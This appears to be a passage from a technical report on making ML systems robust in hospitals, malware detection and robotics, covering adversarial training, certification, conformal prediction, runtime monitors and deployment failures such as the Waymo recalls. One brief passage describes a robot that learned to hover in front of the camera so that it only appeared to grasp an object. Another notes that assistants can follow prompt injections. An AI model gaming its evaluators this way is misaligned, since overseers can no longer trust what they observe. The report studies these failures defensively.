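Verification happens after training, but this section covers it because developers often train networks to be easier to verify.

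### Varying the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as darker or slightly rotated images, and keeps the labels. Domain randomisation randomly varies the lighting, textures, friction and camera position in a simulator for each run. Both usually minimise the average loss over the variations, so they only approximate the worst-case formula, but they take little computation. The alterations must leave the correct answer unchanged. Mirroring is fine for a photograph of a cat but not for a chest X-ray, because it puts the heart on the wrong side.

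The training method of Huang and colleagues, which raised a robot arm's simulated success after camera changes from 16.8% to 87.2%, begins with varied data. The researchers replayed 2,000 recorded demonstrations in a simulator and rendered each moment from the usual camera and from a displaced one. This produced 338,575 pairs of images that called for the same movement. Training on these pairs alone brought success to 79.8%. The rest of the gain came from a penalty for choosing different movements in the two views:

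loss = imitation error + λ × (difference between the two predicted movements)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. When the researchers deliberately compared views of different moments, success fell to 25.8%, so the pairs have to match.

The extra robustness did not reduce ordinary performance. With the camera in its usual place, the final model succeeded in 94.2% of runs, compared with 91.1% for the model trained only on that view. A third model, trained on a public collection of varied camera views, succeeded in only 78.7%, so the quality of the varied data matters.

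Changes in camera position are harder to handle with real cameras. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, built CamVLA, which predicts the robot's movement as seen from the camera and separately estimates where the camera is. They recorded demonstrations from five camera positions, then moved the test cameras up to 15° around a real robot arm, the largest shift they considered typical of daily use. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on five household tasks for two robot models, with and without CamVLA.

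| Camera turned by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 79.0 | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 72.3 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 53.0 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 33.0 |

CamVLA roughly doubled the success rate at 15°, but about 70% of runs still failed. A buyer would probably gain more from a bracket that keeps the camera in place than from either training method.

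### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients are on general wards and 10% on cancer wards, and that its developers can choose between two sepsis models with these losses:

| | General wards | Cancer wards | Average | Worst group |
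|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.184 | 0.22 |

Ordinary training selects model A, and group DRO selects model B. If the hospital expands its cancer unit until half its patients are there, model A's average loss rises to 0.35 and model B's only to 0.20. Model B's average loss cannot exceed 0.22 for any mix of the two groups, as long as the loss within each group stays the same.

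To find such a model, the training program gives each group a weight, then repeatedly multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With equal starting weights, η = 1 and model A's losses, the weight of the cancer wards rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two. The model then learns more from cancer patients until their loss falls.

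Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, most of which they had placed on matching backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group. Group DRO alone raised the worst group to 76.9%, and it made almost no difference on two other datasets. Its benefit was limited because a large network can memorise every training image, which leaves almost no training loss in any group for the method to reduce.

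The method worked much better with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was 96.6%. With ordinary training, the same regularisation lowered the worst group's accuracy to 21.3%, because the rare images were the first that the network failed to fit.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so it cannot protect a group that nobody recorded. Small groups are also a problem. If a hospital has 54 sepsis cases among its youngest patients, as in the Boston-area study, Group DRO could give great weight to unusual features of a few of those cases.

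### Learning from several hospitals

A hospital usually buys a model trained entirely on data from elsewhere. Domain generalisation tries to prepare the model for this by training it on data from several places, or domains, and favouring patterns that hold in all of them. Some methods train the network to represent data from different domains similarly. Invariant risk minimisation trains it to find a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, which is meant to favour patterns that reflect causes rather than coincidences.

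*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each network was trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out, for example sketches. After 45,900 networks had been trained, the paper concluded that carefully implemented ordinary training was as good as the best methods. On one dataset of artworks, cartoons, photographs and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, against a previous best of 84.5%. It benefited from a larger network and data augmentation, which many earlier comparisons had not given it.

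They also found a weakness in how researchers choose a method's settings. The ideal data for choosing them would come from the new hospital, but domain generalisation is meant to work without such data. Some researchers did not report how they chose the settings, so they may have used the test data. A buyer can ask a supplier how it chose the settings and what result ordinary training gave with equal effort.

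Later work is more encouraging in particular cases. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports state-of-the-art results in medical imaging with a method that learns how images differ between domains, then trains the classifier to give the same answer despite those differences. This should work best when hospitals' images differ mainly in appearance, for instance because they stain tissue differently. It helps less with a sepsis alert if hospitals differ in which tests they order and why. Robey also proposes minimising the loss at a chosen quantile of domains, a goal between the average and the worst case, so that one very unusual hospital does not determine the model for all the others.

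### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where Δ is again the set of permitted changes. For each batch of images, the program follows the gradient for several small steps to raise the loss, and after each step moves the image back inside the permitted set if necessary. It then adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

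If the program always found the worst permitted change, a low loss would guarantee that no permitted attack works. In practice, its search can miss that change. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find much worse changes, but they did not prove this.

Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. The best model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

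That model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors when nobody is attacking. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust models were still 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on average, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. A company that expects few attacks could easily lose more from these extra errors than it gains from robustness.

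In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) describes an attack that learns which modifications get a malicious Android app past a detector. The researchers trained seven detectors against this attack, then attacked them again with full knowledge of each one. On average, 9.9% of these attacks succeeded, as did 16.3% of attacks made with a different method called APG. When detectors were trained against APG instead, the learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. The researchers attribute this to APG trying only a narrow range of modifications, so the detectors saw too few in training.

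This resistance reduced the average F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month, on a scale of 0 to 100. The drop varied greatly between detectors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost 1.5 points and missed only 1.9% of the learned attacks, while a linear detector called SecSVM lost almost 18 points. A detector can also look robust by flagging more apps, so the competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) first excludes any detector that flags more than 1% of harmless apps.

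The protection also depends heavily on the threat model assumed in training. In another experiment, the researchers trained detectors against only half of the possible modifications. Attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers who could use all the modifications succeeded 91.3%. A malware author who invents a new way to disguise code may therefore find the hardened detector almost as easy to fool as an ordinary one.

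### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding the best attack. The system makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Developers usually train the model on noisy images so that it can classify the noisy copies accurately.

Suppose the model gives the winning answer on a share p of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance r, the noisy copies of the original and of the shifted input still overlap. The share can therefore fall at most to

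Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer is safe as long as this share stays above one half, which gives the certified radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019):

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. No change smaller than R can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

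The system has to estimate p from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, a cautious lower estimate of p is about 0.87, and the certified radius shrinks to about 0.56. Because p is estimated, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not with certainty. More noise would increase the radius for a given p, but it also hides detail in the image, which tends to lower p.

The radius measures straight-line distance over all the pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change every value by about 3 out of 255. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than half a unit per value. Turning a camera changes most pixels by far more, so the guarantee is little use if the camera is knocked. The method also requires a lot of computation for a robot, which would need 10,000 classifications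 per second to process ten images a second with 1,000 copies of each.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the same idea to defend against an attacker who changes some of the labels a model learns from. This is relevant to malware detectors, whose developers take many labels from outside sources.

### Verifying small networks

Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range, or finds an input for which it does not. The simplest method calculates the range of possible outputs for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron calculates 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the proof is complete. The ranges often become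 too wide after a few layers, so verifiers divide the problem into smaller cases and calculate tighter limits for each.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Several problems came from practical systems. Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions have 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, but the contest allowed about two minutes for each. The contest's malware classifiers had between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters.

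Most of the networks are much smaller than a vision-language-action model, which can have billions of parameters. The largest image network in the contest had 138 million, and some of the problems set for it allowed changes to only one pixel. One set of problems involved an indoor robot's camera, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs for such small movements don't cover shifts of a few centimetres, which are enough to make a robot arm fail.

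Making robustness provable also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 out of 255, one of the competition's networks has 83.54% ordinary accuracy and provably resists attack on 66.04% of images. With changes of up to 8, a similar network has 57.19% ordinary accuracy and provably resists attack on 35.49% of images. An adversarially trained network has 75.28% accuracy under attacks of that size, but without a guarantee.

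Verifiers can be wrong because of programming errors or rounding. The competition's winning program gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, while the fourth-place program gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, anyone relying on a verification result should run a second verifier.

For robots, verification is most useful for small controllers that take measured distances and speeds as inputs. The competition included networks that certify a control system's safety across its whole range of states. Like the speed rule, such a proof does not cover the camera model.

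### Pretraining on large datasets

Developers can also start from a model that has already learned from very large and varied data, then adapt it to their task. Taori and colleagues found that training on more diverse data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

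Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of standard models with the same ordinary accuracy. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically get 68% on the shifted test, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy that gets 70% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

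Training on much more data brought little or no gain in effective robustness. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on a newly collected set of photographs, and one model trained on 300 million images had a slightly negative value. A supplier's statement that a model was trained on enormous amounts of data is therefore weak evidence of robustness, unless the data include the conditions of use.

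Pretraining can also make later repairs easier. Li and colleagues adapted a pretrained robot model to new camera views by adjusting only about 4,000 parameters, which raised its success rate in simulation from under 50% to 87.1%. Such a small adjustment cannot have taught the robot how to handle objects, so the model must already have had most of the skill but processed the new view incorrectly.

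### Whether robustness carries over

Image tests by Taori and colleagues gave little evidence that training a system to withstand one kind of change helps it withstand others. Neighbouring video frames, which look almost identical to people, were a partial exception. On two sets of such frames, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that they still did worse on the frames than standard models of the same design, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average. Reporting only effective robustness, the gain over expected accuracy, would have made this training look helpful.

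*REPLICANT*, a recent study that followed malware detectors for three years, similarly called adaptation to drift and resistance to attack "largely orthogonal". The attacks in this experiment did not adapt as the detectors changed.

| Training | F1 score over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Monthly updates with new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
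| Adversarial training, then monthly updates with new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with new apps and attacked versions | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Adversarial training helped only slightly with drift, and ordinary updates gradually undid part of its protection against attacks. Detectors handled both drift and attacks well only when every update addressed both. The low attack rates understate the risk, because a real attacker would study the updated detector.

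In robotics, Li and colleagues note that models designed to cope with new viewpoints remain sensitive to lighting and cluttered backgrounds. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a case in which robustness did carry over from one kind of change to another. This is plausible when an attack and a natural change expose the same weakness, such as reliance on faint background patterns. Testers cannot safely assume that robustness will carry over in a new system, so they should measure its robustness to each kind of change separately.

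### When the objective is wrong

All of these methods assume a suitable loss function, as Mądry and colleagues state explicitly. If the label or reward is wrong, robust training makes the resulting errors more consistent.

For example, the program that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care predicted those costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so group DRO with these two groups would have found hardly any difference to correct. The model would still have understated the needs of Black patients, and its good worst-group score would have made it look fair.

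The same happens in computer security and robotics. If antivirus products wrongly label a family of malware as harmless, adversarial training on those labels teaches the detector to accept disguised versions too. If a robot's reward counts only deliveries, domain randomisation produces a robot that, in any lighting, makes its deliveries but passes too close to people. None of the robot success rates above measure how close the arm came to people.

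### Changing the objective

The strongest evidence is for better labels, and it comes from hospitals. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from costs to flare-ups of chronic illness, the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group nearly doubled. None of the robust training methods could have produced this change, because the models were predicting the wrong outcome. For malware, labels from later antivirus scans and analysts' checks should raise the limit on what a detector can learn, but waiting for them leaves the detector without labels for the newest malware, where they matter most.

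A causal target is what would happen under a particular action. In the pneumonia project, this meant the risk of death if the hospital sent the patient home. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to estimate it. Existing records can sometimes help if similar patients received different care for reasons unrelated to their risk. They would have helped little for patients with asthma, because nearly all of them went to intensive care, so few records showed what happened to such patients at home.

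Domain generalisation does not solve this problem. If every hospital gives asthmatic patients extra care, asthma predicts survival everywhere, and a method that selects stable patterns will keep asthma as a predictor. Invariant risk minimisation therefore depends on misleading patterns varying between domains. It also had disappointing results in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

Learning from human preferences suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a robot moving considerately. People watch two short recordings and choose the better one. A reward model then learns a score r for each recording so that

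P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then learns to earn a high score.

Developers use this method widely for language models. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a foundation for the models' safety that still needs other defences while they are running. An assistant that has learned to refuse harmful requests can still follow the instructions in a prompt injection.

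The main weakness of training robots on human feedback is that people can judge only what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was trained this way to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More ratings based on the same camera view would have rewarded the hovering too, whereas a second camera or a sensor in the gripper would have exposed it.

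## Limiting use, abstaining and falling back

Training cannot prepare a system for everything, so its owner also has to decide where it may run, when it should decline to answer, and what to use instead. For example, a hospital can switch off a sepsis alert on its children's wards if nobody has tested it there, and rely on the nurses' usual checks.

### Writing operating limits

A usable limit names something measurable and a way to measure it. A limit such as "normal conditions" is useless because nobody can tell when the system has left them. The made-up examples below show usable limits.

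| | Operating limit | How the system can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Adults on wards where the hospital has tested it, once they have a blood count | Age, ward and laboratory fields in the record |
| Malware detector | Windows programs under 100 MB, scanned with a model less than 30 days old | File header, file size and date of the last update |
| Robotaxi | Mapped city streets at up to 40 mph, outside areas with a flood warning | Position on the map, speed and a weather service |
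| Robot arm | Loads under 2 kg, with the camera within 1 cm of its usual position | A force sensor, and a printed marker in the camera's view |

The best checks do not depend on the part of the system that is likely to fail. A file header is a weak check because the malware author writes it. The system cannot detect some changes. If a laboratory switches to equipment that gives slightly higher readings, a sepsis alert will treat them as ordinary, so laboratory staff need to warn whoever runs the alert.

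Limits can also make a system less useful, even when they seem modest. If a sepsis alert had to wait for a blood count, it would come too late for nearly a third of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

In spring 2026, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In Phoenix, vehicles passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The software had failed to recognise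 the construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo kept them off freeways while engineers worked on the software, but service continued as normal on city streets, according to ABC13's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

This restriction was enforceable because it was much broader than the fault. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the software to recognise them, which it was failing to do, whereas a vehicle can determine from its map whether it is on a freeway. Waymo took the same approach in a separate recall, for which NHTSA records tighter weather limits as an interim remedy.

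Waymo installed the new software between 16 and 29 June. It recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and on 30 July it announced the return of its freeway service, starting in Phoenix, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

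The repair was incomplete. A later recall notice, cited in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), describes at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It adds that three vehicles entered closed lanes a few days after a further update on 6 November. However, the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three vehicles to 5 November. If this was the same event, it may have happened before the update, so it can't show whether the update worked.

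California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driving on freeways in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events that led to its November recall, but was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

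Later events suggest that Waymo lifted the limit too early. If vehicles meet n closures in testing and enter none, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of entry is below about 3/n. Showing that vehicles enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 therefore means testing them on about 3,000 closures without entering any. The closures also have to vary, because a vehicle that obeys ramp signs in Phoenix may still drive between cones in California.

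### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

No list of limits covers every condition, so developers often add an out-of-distribution detector. It scores how different an input appears from the training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors use the model they protect. Some measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation, while others flag inputs for which the model's confidence is low.

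Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a model to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A distance-based detector had an area under the curve of only 0.537 because the training had not required the model to learn what separates cats from dogs.

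A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, because it can be low for an ordinary but ambiguous image and high for one unlike its training data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

The usual remedies help only partly. Developers can train a model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of strange images, but in one experiment this reduced its accuracy on familiar objects in changed conditions by more than 10%. They can add an "anything else" category, which works if its examples resemble the inputs that later turn up. Larger models do better, but any detector using the features of the largest one tested would still have an error of over 5% on a difficult comparison.

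Training a model to be robust to a change can also make that change harder to detect. A robot that has learned to respond identically in bright and dim light gives little sign in its output that the light has changed. Developers should therefore decide which changes the model must cope with and which should stop it, and detect the second group with a separate sensor, such as a light meter.

Detectors that examine only the input cannot catch some failures. For example, when attackers start using a legitimate remote-administration program, the file stays the same but its correct classification changes. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also notes that perfect detection is impossible if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. A detector's flag also does not identify the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found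 that several detectors gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of unfamiliar image, so a flag justifies caution but gives little indication of how to fix the problem.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. It works with any model, although a poor model produces wide ranges. For example, the developers of a robot that estimates the distance to the nearest person might want ranges that contain the true distance at least 80% of the time.

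1. They train the model on one set of data and then leave it unchanged.
2. They measure its errors on separate calibration data. Nine measurements give errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14 and 25 cm.
3. They calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration measurements, α is the permitted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. They take the eighth-smallest error, 14 cm, and add it to and subtract it from each new estimate. An estimate of 1.70 m becomes a range of 1.56 to 1.84 m.

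If the new case arises under the same conditions as the calibration data, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are put in order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. The formal requirement is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the ten cases would not change their joint probability. The guarantee is then

P(correct answer is in the range) ≥ 1 − α

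A safety function would need a much higher rate than 80%. For 99%, the developers need at least 99 calibration measurements, because with fewer the method returns an infinitely wide range. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all cases, so the ranges can be right less often for some groups of people or in some places.

For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels. A sepsis model might return "sepsis", "no sepsis" or both, and a natural rule is to abstain when it returns both.

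### Restoring the guarantee after a shift

Suppose six of the nine calibration measurements came from bright areas, with errors of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 cm, and three came from dim areas, with errors of 8, 14 and 25 cm. The robot then moves to a warehouse where two thirds of the cases are dim instead of one third. A range of ±14 cm covered all the bright cases in the sample but only two of the three dim ones. On these figures, coverage falls from 89% to 78%, below the target. The new case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, because large errors have become more common.

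Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct this by weighting each calibration error by the likelihood ratio:

w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

where P_train now describes the calibration data. A bright case has a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and a dim one a weight of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. If the new case is dim, the total weight is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11, and the range must cover 80% of that, or 8.8. Errors up to 14 cm have a combined weight of 7, and errors up to 25 cm have one of 9, so the range widens to ±25 cm.

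The estimate of 1.70 m is now a range of 1.45 to 1.95 m. A robot that must slow down whenever somebody might be within 1.5 m would do so with the weighted range, but would continue at full speed with the original one.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary ranges were right 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the known ratio brought this back to 90.8%. However, the results varied more from one split to another, because weighting makes the method rely heavily on a few cases. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

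(Σw)² / Σw²

In the robot example this is 81/13.5 = 6, so the nine measurements are worth about six.

The correction does not cover concept drift. Every condition in use must also appear in the calibration data, since no weight can make up for having no dim cases. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the ratio is known. Developers can easily find the ratio by counting bright and dim areas, but for whole camera images or patient records they have to estimate it, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that, even with the right ratio, the guarantee is an average over the calibration samples that developers might have drawn. An unlucky sample can therefore give worse coverage for as long as the system uses it.

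### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The ordinary guarantee does not hold against attackers. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that adversarial inputs break exchangeability and that imperceptible changes can drastically reduce coverage. Weighting does not solve this. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the standard method assumes the new distribution does not depend on the data already collected. Malware authors break this assumption because they choose their files after studying the detector. If they find a file among the misses that the guarantee permits, they can use it repeatedly without altering it.

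Robust versions of the method enlarge the sets so that the guarantee holds for every change within a stated threat model. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends this to attackers who tamper with the calibration data. Another approach, in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), keeps the ordinary sets and calculates how far their coverage can fall. All of these results assume a limit on what the attacker can change, so they are little help if a malware author can add any amount of harmless code to a program.

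An attacker may also want to make prediction sets larger, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes them as uninformative as possible. If a detector abstains on thousands of files, security staff cannot examine them all and may release a malicious one. The certificates in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* are designed to protect coverage and do not prevent an attacker from enlarging the sets.

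### Handing control to a simple controller

A robot can run a large model that nobody has verified if a simpler controller can take over in time. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex design. A complex controller, such as a vision-language-action model, normally moves the robot. A monitor checks many times a second whether a simple backup controller, which engineers have tested or proved correct, could still keep the robot safe. The backup takes over just before it would become unable to do so, and usually brakes.

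The monitor therefore has to react while there is still room to stop. Suppose that a mobile robot travels at v = 2 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at u = 1.6 m/s. It takes t = 0.3 s to react and then slows down at a = 2 m/s². Its laser scanner can be wrong by e = 0.1 m. The distance at which the backup must take over is

D = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a) + e = 0.6 + 1.0 + 2.08 + 0.1 = 3.78 m

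More than half of the 3.78 m is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. At 1 m/s the robot needs 1.93 m. If a wet floor halves its deceleration to 1 m/s², it needs 6.38 m at the higher speed, and a monitor set to 3.78 m would act too late. Either the robot must be restricted to dry floors, or the monitor must assume a wet one.

The design protects people however badly the model behaves, but only from dangers that the monitor can measure. For example, it can keep a robot from hitting a nurse, but not from handing her the wrong medicine. The monitor also needs its own sensors, because if it uses the same camera and perception software as the model, both can miss the same person.

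Some checks during operation do not use a Simplex design. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot model that writes a short plan and then generates several possible sequences of movements. A simulation predicts the result of each sequence, and a vision-language model picks the one that best matches the plan. This improved success on familiar tasks by 8%, but the checker is itself a large learned model, and the best of several sequences can still be dangerous.

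### What falling back means in each setting

When a sepsis alert stays silent, staff may assume the patient is fine. If the patient is outside the alert's limits, the screen should therefore show "no score" and the reason, never a low score. The hospital also needs another way to screen these patients, which it won't have if it gave up manual screening when it installed the alert.

A malware detector has to allow or block a file. If p is the probability that the file is malicious, blocking is the cheaper choice when

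p × cost of an infection > (1 − p) × cost of blocking a harmless file

If an infection does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a file, the detector should block any file with more than about a 0.1% probability of being malware. If the file belongs to software that a hospital's laboratory cannot work without, wrongly blocking it may do as much harm as an infection, and the threshold rises to 50%. The detector can also run a doubtful file on an isolated machine first, but this delays the user, and some malware stays inactive until it has left such a machine.

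A robot arm can usually stop, although freezing is the wrong response if it is pressing somebody's hand against a table. Choosing a fallback is harder for a robotaxi. The Cruise vehicle that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out its software's fallback, which was to pull over after the collision. Stopping in a traffic lane can also be dangerous, particularly on a freeway.

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and stalled vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*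 (2025) points to the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote human helpers. An operator that plans for occasional, unrelated stops will have too few staff when one event stops hundreds of vehicles at once.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new rules that require driverless vehicles to leave an area that emergency officials have closed to them. Moving vehicles should therefore stay out of the way, but a vehicle that has stalled or has no connection may be unable to comply.

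### People as the fallback

Many plans end with a person who takes over or checks the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, makes this safeguard less reliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases. All of them could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

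The trial was small and involved no real patients, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be on a ward. Errors were also unusually common, and a reviewer who sees one wrong answer in a hundred may become less watchful than one who sees three in six.

When a system abstains, it should hide its best guess at least until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Managers can test reviewers by occasionally inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

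Reviewers also need enough time. If a company scans 100,000 files a day and its detector abstains on 1% of them, reviewing those files at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 analysts working eight-hour shifts. In robotics, people usually have only seconds to respond, and Cruise's remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging. A remote operator is a useful fallback only if the robot can stay safe by itself until the operator understands the situation.

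## Monitoring after deployment

Tests, limits and fallbacks are based on what people knew before release, and conditions can change afterwards without anyone noticing. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts who work on AI in hospitals. One recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. A sepsis alert that used those results would have kept producing scores from the wrong data.

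### What to watch

| What to watch | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | New kinds of patient or file, broken sensors, changed units | Concept drift, and whether a change matters |
| Outputs | At once | A jump or fall in the number of alerts | Errors that the model makes confidently |
| Staff responses | Minutes to days | Alerts that staff find useless | Errors that staff make too |
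| Outcomes | Days to months, or never | Falling accuracy, including from concept drift | Faults in the label itself |

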